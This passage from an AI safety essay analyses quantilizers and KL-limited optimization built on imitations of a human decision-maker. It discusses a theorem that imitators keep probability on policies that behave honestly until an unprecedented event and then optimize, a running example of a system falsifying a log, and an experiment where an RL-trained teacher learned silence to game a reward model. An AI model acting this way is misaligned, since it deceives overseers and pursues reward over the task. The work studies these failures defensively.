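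Other measures of distance are much worse. Total variation distance is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With a limit of 0.1 on that distance, a system could falsify the log 10% of the time even if the base gave that plan no probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that are optimal for the score gain probability. Quantilization and a limit on KL divergence both rule out actions to which the base gives no probability, but a Bayesian imitator gives almost every action some probability.

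### Why more records don't settle it

The paper's main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction whose hypotheses include every pattern a computer program could produce. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Nobody can run this method exactly, but it is about as careful and open-minded as a learner could be.

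The proof relies on events that have never happened before. Let E be the first day on which both of the city's main roads are closed. Any program that describes Ana's behaviour has a twin that does exactly the same until E happens and afterwards does whatever achieves some high target on U. The twin needs extra code to recognize E, compute U and state the target, plus a fixed amount of code for the search. If these additions come to c bits, the twin's starting weight is at least 2^−c times the original's.

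Before E happens, the twin and the original make identical predictions, so Bayes' rule changes their weights by the same factor. Ten years of honest records support "Ana is honest" and "Ana is honest until both roads close" equally well. Every program has a twin, so on the day the roads close the twins together hold at least 2^−c of all the weight. If π is the policy that the twins now follow, then for every course of action a,

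ξ(a) ≥ 2^−c · π(a).

The high-scoring policy π is therefore within c bits of the imitator, no matter how long the imitator has been learning. In the theorem, c is K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, the number u encodes the target score, and d is a constant.

Simple unprecedented events never run out, since even the date is new each day. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows extremely slowly over time. A system that doesn't need to optimize right away can also imitate Ana perfectly until such an event, using none of its KL budget, and then start optimizing.

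The quantilizer's stricter cap does not prevent this, because the proof limits the ratio π(a)/ξ(a) for every course of action, just as the cap does. Rearranging the inequality gives π(a) ≤ ξ(a)/q when q = 2^−c, so the cap permits π. A q-quantilizer over whole courses of action gets the highest expected U that the cap allows, so it must score at least as well as π, and if π is close to outright maximization, the quantilizer is too.

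Suppose c = 17 and a hypothesis has a weight of only 2^−17, or one in 131,072. If Ana is certain to take the highest-scoring action under that hypothesis, the action has a probability of at least 2^−17 under the mixture, which is enough to fill the whole top fraction of a quantilizer with q = 2^−17.

How worrying this is depends on c, which by the theorem doesn't grow with the amount of data but could still be large. Counting the parcels in a log takes a short program, but a score from a large neural network might take millions of bits to describe, and so might the search for a good plan in a realistic world. If c were 1,000, no quantilizer that anyone would build could reach the twins. Still, the theorem undermines the idea that enough records would make an imitator's leftover probability harmless, and it gives a reason to expect simple misbehaviour to keep more of that probability than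 complicated misbehaviour.

### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model whose base version predicts text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and a system trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. Another model rated how positive each student reply was, and the system earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on that rating. Mixtral also supplied the base policy, which was its prediction of what the teacher would write.

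Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the system had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it was either too weak to restrain the system once it had found a strategy with a high enough reward, or so strong that the system learned nothing. They therefore built the limit into the network itself.

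With a budget of 20 nats, the system learned to say nothing as the teacher, rather than to encourage the student as one might expect. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which is worth 0.5. The system used most of its budget on the first few empty lines. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. The system also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more exchanges and so more reward. With 10 nats, the budget was too small to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but the system still used nearly all of it to move towards silence.

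The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each side won, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base | 11.3 to 88.7 (±3.6) | 4.0 to 96.0 (±2.2) |
| 10 nats against base | 15.3 to 84.7 (±4.1) | 29.0 to 71.0 (±5.1) |
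| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 to 82.3 (±4.3) | 14.3 to 85.7 (±4.0) |

More optimization made the teacher worse and simpler. When the researchers doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens and kept the total divergence budget the same, the budget per token halved, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A small divergence per token is therefore not reassuring if the conversation is long.

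The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering with silence when a student writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the system with a 10-nat budget stayed within it relative to Mixtral but far exceeded it relative to real teachers, which is the gap the theorem predicts. But they are guessing, because they didn't count any real conversations.

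The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the system had learned to collect much less reward than in the others. It doesn't test the theorem's claim that near-optimal policies are simple enough to matter, because silence's simplicity has nothing to do with its being the best strategy. Mixtral imitates a vast range of writers, so its uncertainty about which kind of transcript it is continuing may be larger than a good predictor's uncertainty about Ana.

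Cohen and colleagues did not test a quantilizer either, but their result implies that one could also choose silence. A policy that is silent in every conversation can stay within 20 nats of the base distribution only if that distribution gives silent conversations a total probability of at least one in 485 million. A quantilizer with a q that small would have enough silent conversations to fill its top fraction, and it would choose them unless others scored higher.

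One reader, replying to a forum post about the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, compared the result to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The reader wondered whether it would help to penalize behaviour that looks odd at any scale, both token by token and in summary. A summary such as "the teacher never spoke" might look stranger than any single blank line. The reader noted that someone would have to test whether a summary of bad behaviour gets a low probability.

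### Spread made by raising the temperature

If a predictor's distribution is too narrow, a designer can simply widen it. Language models have a setting for this, the sampling temperature T. The rule, which *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) applies to survey answers, is to raise every probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

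new p(a) ∝ p(a)^(1/T)

At T = 1 the distribution doesn't change. Higher temperatures flatten it, and as T grows without limit, all actions with nonzero probability approach being equally likely. The table shows the results of applying the rule to Ana's original predictor and then running a quantilizer with q = 0.1 on the new distribution.

| Temperature | Base: A | Base: B | Base: C | Quantilizer uses the depot (B) | Quantilizer falsifies the log (C) |
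|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 9% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.867 | 0.084 | 0.049 | 51% | 49% |
| No limit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0% | 100% |

At a temperature of 4, the quantilizer no longer reschedules the drivers, even at q = 0.1. But the base distribution's expected cost has risen almost 4,900-fold, and the system now falsifies the log about half the time, compared with one time in ten with the original predictor and q = 0.0001.

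Raising the temperature does damage because it pulls the ratios between probabilities toward 1. The original predictor gave the depot nine times the probability of fraud. At a temperature of 4, that ratio falls to the fourth root of 9, or about 1.7. Ana's strong preference for one of these rare plans over the other was the most useful information in the tail of the distribution, and the higher temperature removes most of it.

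Raising the temperature can even make absurd plans likely if there are enough of them. Suppose the predictor also gives a probability of one in a trillion to each of 10,000 absurd plans, such as sending every van to the wrong city. Their combined probability is one in 100 million, but at a temperature of 4 it rises to about 90%, because the rule boosts less likely actions more. Language models apply temperature to one token at a time, so the figures for a whole plan would differ, but unlikely continuations still gain the most.

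Language models' answers usually vary less than people's, so researchers who use the models in place of survey respondents have tried raising the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the models in *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, showed between 10% and 72% of human variability. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in two models fine-tuned on an international survey of values. The spread of answers rose from 50% to 51% of the human spread in one model and from 62% to 65% in the other.

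Higher temperatures increase variation more, but the effect differs between models. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) tested temperatures up to 2 in a word-association task. A group of 100 people scored 38.4 for variability, while three models reached 33.8, 27.5 and 2.6. In an operations-management experiment, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that raising the temperature narrowed the gap between the model's answers and people's.

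So temperature can sometimes produce roughly the right amount of spread. But these studies compare a model with a group of people, and a quantilizer needs the spread to fall on actions that Ana might take. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) points out that temperature can only add randomness to the distribution a model already has. If the model has learned almost nothing about Ana's rare choices, raising the temperature won't reveal them.

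### When a weak predictor misses the good action

A predictor's ignorance can also make it assign too little probability to actions that the person would certainly take. In Taylor's example, a human and an AI system can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the system can't use the human's method. The designer trains the system to imitate how the human fills in the grid, and uses the imitation as the base distribution. The imitation usually gets the puzzle wrong, so a quantilizer over it will rarely solve the puzzle either, unless q is very small.

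Suppose, for example, that the puzzle has 50 empty cells and the imitator fills each one correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It completes the whole grid correctly about once in 70,000 attempts. A 0.01-quantilizer that scores correct grids highest would then solve about one puzzle in 700, whereas a competent human solves nearly all of them. The quantilizer would solve every puzzle only if q were about 1/70,000 or less.

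A perfect predictor of that human would put nearly all its probability on the correct grid, and that concentration is desirable here. The weak imitator spreads its probability very widely, but almost entirely over wrong grids. Management decisions are similar when a plan works only if its parts fit together. A predictor that has learned roughly what Ana's schedules look like may produce thousands of different schedules in which two drivers need the same van.

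### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the ordinary Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. A system may then take an action only if the imitator has established that the person might take it, whereas an ordinary imitator allows any action unless it has established that the person never would.

The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis assigns to it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the leftover is the probability that the imitator asks the person to choose instead.

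Suppose two hypotheses about Ana remain, with equal weight.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Ask Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | – |
| Ordinary imitator (average) | 0.945 | 0.05 | 0.005 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator (lowest) | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 |

A 0.005-quantilizer over the ordinary imitator always falsifies the log, but no quantilizer over the pessimistic imitator ever does, because one of the hypotheses that the pessimistic imitator still uses assigns zero probability to fraud.

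The guarantee requires Ana's true policy to be among the hypotheses. If its starting weight is w and the designer sets α below ε·w, then with a probability of at least 1 − ε the imitator never drops it. As long as the true policy remains, the lowest probability for any action can't exceed Ana's real probability of taking it. A quantilizer over the pessimistic imitator therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ ν(a)/q ≤ Ana(a)/q,

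where ν is now the pessimistic imitator and Ana(a) is the real probability. For the plans that the system picks itself, the cost bound now applies to Ana's own expected cost. Cohen and colleagues prove the equivalent for KL divergence: any policy within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is within the same budget of the person. The twin hypotheses do no harm here. The imitator may never refute them, but under this rule an extra hypothesis can only lower an action's probability and make the imitator ask more often.

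Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate their design with a travel agent whose three clients each want a particular mix of restaurants and leave if the recommendations don't match it. The imitator starts with about half a million hypotheses about how the agent chooses. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the agent for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Only three steps in eight required a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of those steps.

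They prove that, in general, the sum of the cubed probability of asking over all time steps is finite. This still allows many questions. If the probability at step t were t^−0.4, for example, the system would ask about 420 times in the first 10,000 steps and 6,600 times in the first million.

Nobody knows how to build a practical version for anything as complicated as a person. The designer has to set α below the starting weight of the true policy, which is unknown. If hypotheses start with weights that depend on program length, and the shortest description of Ana takes a million bits, then α must be smaller than 2^−1,000,000, and the imitator may have to keep a vast number of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues mention that a collection of separately trained models might serve as a substitute. However, models with the same blind spot would agree on the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues are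 reluctant to recommend the substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless someone can argue that the collection covers every possibility that matters.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives an algorithm for sampling from a collection of k models. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and calculates the probability that each of the k models gives it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R failed attempts, it gives no answer. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

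With s = 1 and a single attempt, the algorithm produces each output with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it, which is the pessimistic rule. Unlike the pessimistic imitator, it is practical to run. But its guarantee compares it with the safest models in the collection, none of which has to resemble Ana. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the algorithm will often give no answer.

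*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can learn safely where some mistakes are permanent. It asks a mentor for help and applies the answers to similar situations, and the fraction of the time it needs to ask falls towards zero. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) look for hypotheses that are both cautious and plausible, and leave practical safeguards as an open problem.

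Some readers objected that this caution gives up too much. One replied to the forum post that the plan works only until someone wants a system to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another observed that people could happily reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit a superhuman system, and they aim for performance that is moderately superhuman but not catastrophic.

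Even that aim may be too high for a quantilizer over one predictable person. As long as Ana's true policy is among the hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator gives each action at most the probability that Ana gives it. The total probability of actions that score higher than her favourite is therefore at most her δ, and the quantilizer itself picks one of them with probability at most δ/q. If Ana would never use the second depot, the system will never choose it for her. It will reschedule the drivers or ask her what to do, and asking can lead to a better plan only if Ana thinks of one.

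## Varying the circumstances in which the person decides

The writer whom the 2019 commenter asked accepted the question's premise and tentatively suggested a way round it. Even if a perfect predictor assigns probability 1 to Ana rescheduling the drivers, a designer can ask what she would do in slightly different circumstances. The designer could reorder the options on her list or present the list differently. In a physical setting, the designer could suppose that Ana felt slightly colder or warmer, or had just thought of a random word or sentence. The predictor may assign probability 1 to a single answer each time, but if the answers differ between circumstances, together they form a distribution.

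### A distribution over starting states

Call each version of the circumstances a starting state, s. Let f(s) be the action that the predictor expects in that state, and let μ(s) be the probability that the designer gives to the state. The base distribution is then

γ(a) = Σ μ(s),

where the sum runs over the states in which f(s) = a. If all the states are equally likely, γ(a) is simply the share of them that lead to a.

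The formula resembles the earlier one for a predictor with no information about whether the depot is open. The weights in that formula were frequencies in the world, which we could have estimated better with more records. Someone has to choose μ, however, because no fact about Ana determines how often a designer should imagine her feeling cold, or which sentences should pass through her mind.

A better predictor would not remove this kind of spread, because the proposal already assumes a perfect one. Sampling is also easy. The designer draws a state, runs the predictor once and notes the action. Whether the base distribution has a low expected cost and gives better actions enough probability depends on μ and on how easily Ana changes her mind.

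Suppose the designer picks 1,000 equally likely states. Ana reschedules the drivers (A) in 900 of them, uses the second depot (B) in 99 and falsifies the log (C) in one.

| q | States the quantilizer keeps | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 1,000 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 99 that lead to B, 1 that leads to C | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 9 that lead to B, 1 that leads to C | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.1 |
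| 0.001 | 1 that leads to C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

At q = 0.1 this is much better than any result with Ana's original predictor. The quantilizer based on that predictor stopped choosing plan A only at q = 0.0001, and then it falsified the log one time in ten. But the improvement depends on the numbers I assumed for the states. A different set of 1,000 states might have led to the depot 90 times and to fraud 10 times, and then a 0.1-quantilizer would be no safer than the old one at q = 0.0001.

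### Selection among states

When a quantilizer ranks Ana's actions by U, it also ranks the starting states, because each state leads to one action. As q shrinks, the quantilizer in effect searches for the state in which Ana does whatever scores highest. At q = 0.001, that might be the one state in a thousand in which she has just thought "nobody ever checks the log" and decides to commit fraud. The system then carries out the plan she would have made after that thought, even though the real Ana never has it.

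The cost bound still applies, because no state becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under μ. But it gives useful protection only if the states that lead Ana to act badly are rare, and the designer now partly determines how rare they are. Sentences drawn from Ana's own emails will probably include few that lead to fraud, while sentences drawn from crime novels may include more. If 50 of the 1,000 states lead to fraud, a 0.05-quantilizer commits fraud every time.

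A designer could check for this by reading sampled plans, but would have to read about 3,000 and find no fraud in any of them to be 95% confident that fewer than one state in 1,000 leads to fraud. Even that result would give no useful guarantee at q = 0.001. The designer would also have to recognise the harm from reading the plan, and quantilizers are meant to guard against harms that nobody has thought of.

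### How order, framing and mood affect people

Researchers have measured how several such changes affect human choices, with very uneven results. Elections are useful for studying order because many jurisdictions rotate or randomize the names on the ballot. Ho and Imai (2008) found that major-party candidates generally gain one to three percentage points from being listed first, and that the effect is largest in nonpartisan races, at three points. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, used over 29,000 California local elections with random ballot order. All candidates did better in first place, and non-white candidates gained significantly more than white ones. But MIT Election Lab's research overview, *Ballot order effects*, mentions studies that found scant evidence of an advantage, and one that found a substantial effect in 48% of 118 Ohio races.

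A gain of three points means the order changed the votes of at least three people in a hundred. The other 97 may well have voted the same way whatever the order. So shuffling the list would usually leave a base distribution built on one person as a point mass. The few people whose votes do change probably had little information about the candidates. Nonpartisan ballots don't show party labels, and other election research has found stronger order effects in less publicized contests and in races without an incumbent.

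Framing can have a much larger effect. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes against it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that about 70% of the first group chose the certain option, against only 20% of the second. So the wording must have decided the choice for at least half of these people. A base distribution that mixed the two wordings equally would model each of those people as equally likely to choose either programme.

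The framing effect has mostly held up, though at a smaller size. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tried to replicate 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and framing was among the ten that replicated consistently. Gaines puts the effect in that project at between 53% and 67% of the original. Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, tested a critic's suggestion that ambiguous wording had produced the effect, and found that it persisted with more precise wording. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, lists four replications, all successful.

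Gaines got a different result in the autumn of 2020 after asking 1,000 Americans about loosening pandemic restrictions in their own state. Responses to the two wordings differed by only about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Gaines compared this with 11 other estimates from the same year. None was as large as the original, but most were at least as large as the one from the 36 samples.

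Gaines found weak signs that people who take a decision seriously are easier to sway. The gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, compared with 6 among those who did not. The first group had only 134 people, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, high stakes don't make a preference firm. The two disease programmes save the same number of people on average, so the choice is close to a tie however many lives depend on it.

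Klein and colleagues also replicated an effect of question order. Americans were more willing to let North Korean reporters into the United States if they had first answered whether North Korea should let American reporters in. The gambling experiments described earlier found no effect of question order on how often people repeated their choices. The difference is probably that the question about American reporters makes people think about fairness, which bears on their next answer, while reordering gambles doesn't bring any such consideration to mind.

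The random word in the 2019 proposal is more like the two findings that failed to replicate. In one study, people estimated the time of day in four photographs, two of which contained an American flag, and then answered political questions. In the other, they answered questions on a web page with a faint picture of banknotes in the background. Neither cue had the originally reported effect on people's views. Nobody in that project tested random words, but these results are discouraging for any plan that relies on incidental cues.

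The evidence on temperature is weaker still. Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, reported that when it was 10°F warmer outside, American immigration judges made 6.55% fewer decisions in favour of asylum applicants, even though hearings took place in climate-controlled rooms. They linked this to mood and appetite for risk. Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found errors in the data, such as matching the court in Arlington, Virginia, with the weather in Arlington, Texas. Correcting the errors cut the estimate by two-thirds, and extending the period from 2000–2004 to 1990–2019 reversed its sign.

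Heyes and Saberian then recovered their result by leaving out Chinese applicants. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, saw no good reason to exclude them and concluded that only publication bias or similar filtering of results could explain the evidence as a whole. A related study in New South Wales found essentially no effect of temperature on criminal cases, while others in Texas and India did find effects. Even the original estimate is only about one percentage point, or roughly one changed decision in 93. None of this research manipulated how warm anyone felt indoors, but it gives little reason to expect a slightly warmer office to change Ana's plan.

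### Whether a predictor would get these effects right

The proposal assumes a perfect predictor, but a designer would have to use a real one, and language models don't react to such changes as people do. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the demographic and political profiles of survey respondents. Each simulated person then read a news-style passage on crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and rated federal spending. Among real people, a passage moved opinion on its own topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Among simulated people, the average was 0.64 with Qwen and 0.45 with Gemma. The models roughly reproduced the pattern of which passages moved which opinions. Giving each simulated person stable values and opinions reduced the overreaction, but the effects remained several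 times too large.

Suppose opinions follow a bell curve centred on the line between yes and no. A shift of 0.10 standard deviations would then move about 4% of people across the line, and a shift of 0.64 would move about 24%. A designer who built a base distribution from the first model would predict that the passage changes about six times as many decisions as it really does. Most of that spread would come from the predictor, which was the 2019 commenter's original complaint. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found a similar mismatch when they reran a survey experiment on how accurate people judge information to be. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the sizes varied from model to model.

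With order, language models often err in the opposite direction, reacting less than people do. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people favoured the early positions in a randomly ordered list far more than most language models did. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pronounced bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost none in models that reason at length before answering. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose options near the start of the list more often as the list grew, although the correct answers were evenly spread.

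A model might have the right amount of order bias but the wrong kind. *GYROval* (2026) recounts that survey researchers found people tend to favour early items in lists they read and late items in lists they hear. Many language models instead tend to pick whichever option is labelled "A". A predictor with that bias could forecast that Ana would switch plans after a reshuffle, when she would actually ignore the labels. The company could test for this by shuffling Ana's real lists and comparing her choices with the forecasts.

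### Near-ties and firm decisions

Language models' own order effects are also useful because researchers can control how close the options are. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had seven openly available models choose between pairs of investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and level of risk. They presented every pair in both orders. If a model picked the same position both times, it had chosen by position.

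This happened in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, in 14% of those where one offered a higher return at a higher risk, and in 42% of those where the two were about equally attractive by the model's own estimated preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) suggests that models that always answer "A" to a forced choice are expressing indifference. Treating those answers as an even split explained the models' other choices better.

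These are models, not people, but the ballot results support the same conclusion. To see why, suppose Ana rates rescheduling the drivers at 10, using the depot at 9 and falsifying the log at −50, and always picks the plan with the highest rating. A change of state can shift the difference between any two ratings by at most b points. If b is less than 1, she reschedules the drivers in every state, and the base distribution is still a point mass. If b is between 1 and 60, she may use the depot in some states, but she never falsifies the log. She could falsify it only if b is above 60.

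Small changes to Ana's circumstances therefore have an advantage over raising a model's sampling temperature, which made fraud almost as likely as the depot. They add plans that she nearly chose and leave out those she would never consider. But they add nothing where her preference is firm. Elsewhere they add only plans that she rates almost as highly as her first choice, and, as with the gambles, these help only if U measures something that she overlooked.

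Random sentences don't fit this picture very well, because a sentence can change what Ana believes. If she had just thought that the auditors wanted the log to show planned delivery times rather than actual ones, she might enter false times in good conscience. One such thought could move her rating of plan C by more than 60 points, even though it seems like no bigger a change than any other thought.

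If Ana's decision is firm, the designer would have to change the circumstances more to get varied choices, by imagining her exhausted, frightened or misinformed. Her good record comes from ordinary days, so it is little evidence of how well she decides in such states. The predictor would also have few records of her in them, so its forecasts would be partly guesswork. And if Ana would use the depot only after three nights without sleep, her usual good judgement is little reason to trust that plan.

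### The jacket objection

The writer who made the proposal also pointed out a problem with it. Slightly changing the temperature of a room makes people worse at deciding whether to wear a jacket, because someone who feels warm leaves the jacket behind even though it is just as cold outside. The temperature was a reason for the choice, so changing it makes the decision worse in the same way as hiding the depot's closure from the predictor. If U also rewards travelling light, the quantilizer will favour the states in which the room is too warm.

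The writer thought such changes would be fine in most cases and hoped different domains could use different variations. For the jacket, a designer could shuffle a list of clothes but keep the temperature fixed. For Ana's delivery plan, the designer could safely vary her office temperature because it is unrelated to the vans.

This is a reasonable hope, but the variation has to be irrelevant to the merits of the plans and still affect the choice. A careful person mostly responds to what is relevant, so few changes will do both. Framing seems the best candidate. Ana might choose different plans depending on whether she reads that 40 of 60 parcels will arrive on time or that 20 of 60 will be late, even though the information is the same. The order of a list can carry information about the plans. If her software normally puts the cheapest plan first, she may reasonably treat the first position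 as a sign of low cost, and a shuffled list would mislead her.

None of these variations adds a new plan to the list of options. If the second depot isn't on Ana's list and the change in circumstances doesn't make her think of it, she won't choose it, whatever the order of the options or the temperature.

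## The options that occur to the person

The writer who proposed varying Ana's circumstances had a broader reason to expect some variety even from a predictable person. The writer suggested that on any occasion a person "could have" followed many plans, and that people miss them mostly because the plans don't occur to them, rather than because they judge them bad. If so, Ana's long record of rescheduling the drivers is weak evidence that she objects to the second depot. A designer could then build the base distribution from the plans that come to her mind, and use her judgement only to remove the ones she would refuse.

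### Three meanings of "could have"

Most of the plans Ana didn't follow never occurred to her. She could have followed them only in the sense that she had the means. She had the keys to the second depot, but she also had the means to send every van to the wrong city. She had the means to follow an enormous number of plans, and most of them were useless or harmful.

Ana thought of some other plans and rejected them. She could have followed one of these in the sense that she would have chosen it if she had weighed things differently. But she judged against them, and her judgement was the reason for using her as a model.

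There are also plans that Ana would accept if someone showed them to her. She could have followed one of these in the sense that the only obstacle was that she hadn't thought of it or mildly preferred something else. The proposal needs this meaning, which overlaps with the other two. Ana may never have thought of the depot and be glad to hear of it. Or she may have thought of it, preferred to reschedule, and still be content if a colleague sends the vans there.

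People can also leave a plan unconsidered on purpose. *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) models people who choose only among the options they consider, called their consideration set. Its examples include a doctor in a hurry who overlooks the relevant disease and a voter who deliberately ignores some candidates whatever their policies. Ana may leave falsifying the log unconsidered for a reason like the voter's, since honest people don't usually weigh up fraud and reject it each time. A designer who added everything Ana doesn't consider would add both the plans she overlooks and the plans she would never entertain.

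### Why her record can't separate the cases

In Manzini and Mariotti's model, each option a comes to mind with some probability m(a), independently of the others. The person then takes whichever of these options she likes best. She therefore chooses a only if it comes to mind and everything she prefers to it does not:

P(a) = m(a) · Π (1 − m(b)),

where the product runs over all the options b that she prefers to a. If nothing comes to mind, she does some default thing, such as walking out of the shop.

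Two very different Anas could have produced the record in the delivery example, in which she reschedules with probability 0.9999 and uses the depot with probability 0.00009. (Leave the falsified log aside for now.)

| | Ana rejects the depot | Ana overlooks the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Plan she prefers | rescheduling | the depot |
| Rescheduling comes to mind | 99.99% of days | 99.999% of days |
| The depot comes to mind | 90% of days | 0.009% of days |
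| She reschedules | 99.99% of days | 99.99% of days |
| She uses the depot | 0.009% of days | 0.009% of days |
| She uses the depot when rescheduling is impossible | 90% of days | 0.009% of days |

The first Ana thinks of the depot on nine days in ten and nearly always prefers to reschedule. The second would choose the depot whenever she thought of it, but she thinks of it only about once in 11,000 days. A quantilizer that picks the depot goes against the first Ana's preference, but it does what the second would have chosen if she had thought of it. A predictor of Ana's choices, however accurate, gives the same probabilities in both cases.

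The last row of the table shows how an observer could tell them apart. Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices can reveal both what people prefer and how often each option comes to mind, if the observer sees them choose from enough different sets of options. The method needs no questions about what the person was thinking. For three options, it is enough to know how often the person does nothing when only two of them are available. If N(A, B) is that frequency when only A and B are available, then

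1 − m(B) = √( N(A, B) · N(B, D) / N(A, D) ).

Let D be a third plan, hiring a courier. Suppose Ana leaves the parcels until the next day on 7% of the days when her only alternatives are rescheduling and the depot, 56% of the days when they are the depot and a courier, and 8% of the days when they are rescheduling and a courier. The square root of 0.07 × 0.56 / 0.08 is 0.7, which is the share of days when the depot doesn't come to mind, so it does come to mind on 30% of days.

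This works only if the depot is equally likely to come to mind whatever else is available. Manzini and Mariotti show that if attention can vary freely with the set of options, their model fits any pattern of choices, so an observer can learn nothing by fitting it. The assumption seems doubtful for Ana. If she couldn't reschedule the drivers, she would probably keep thinking until she found something else, and might think of the depot for the first time in years. An observer would then wrongly conclude that she had been rejecting it all along.

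### How many options people think of

Sport and chess are convenient for studying option generation because researchers can show someone a position, ask for possible moves, and have experts rate them. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) did an early study of skilled players using this method. In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) studied athletes and proposed that in familiar situations people generate a few options, better ones first, and do well to take one of the first. In their experiment, strategies that produced fewer options led to better and more consistent decisions.

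Hepler (2008), in *Decision-Making in Sport*, describes this experiment and a follow-up. Handball players watched attacks, named moves that the player with the ball could make, and then picked the best. In both studies, they picked the first move they had named about 60% of the time. Hepler objected that the players could have considered several moves silently and named the best one first, which would also explain why the first was so often the best. In Hepler's own study, 72 people did a similar task with basketball videos and took their first option in 70% of trials. Earlier options were again better than later ones. People who took their first option were faster and more confident, but they didn't make better decisions.

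Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues (2017), in *The ecological rationality of children's option generation and decision making*, showed soccer clips to 97 boys aged 6 to 13 from a professional academy. Each clip froze just before a player had to act, and the boys had either 7.5 or 30 seconds to mark possible moves on a tablet. They marked 2.21 moves on average and picked the first as the best 74% of the time, compared with about 45% expected by chance. The quality of the moves fell steeply from the first to the last, but the scoring accounts for some of this. A move scored zero unless two coaches had both thought of it, so good moves that the coaches had missed also scored zero, and those are the moves a quantilizer would be used to find. Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues, in *A developmental perspective on option generation and selection*, tested 73 children four times over a longer period and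 again found that they generated only a few options and tended to generate the better ones first.

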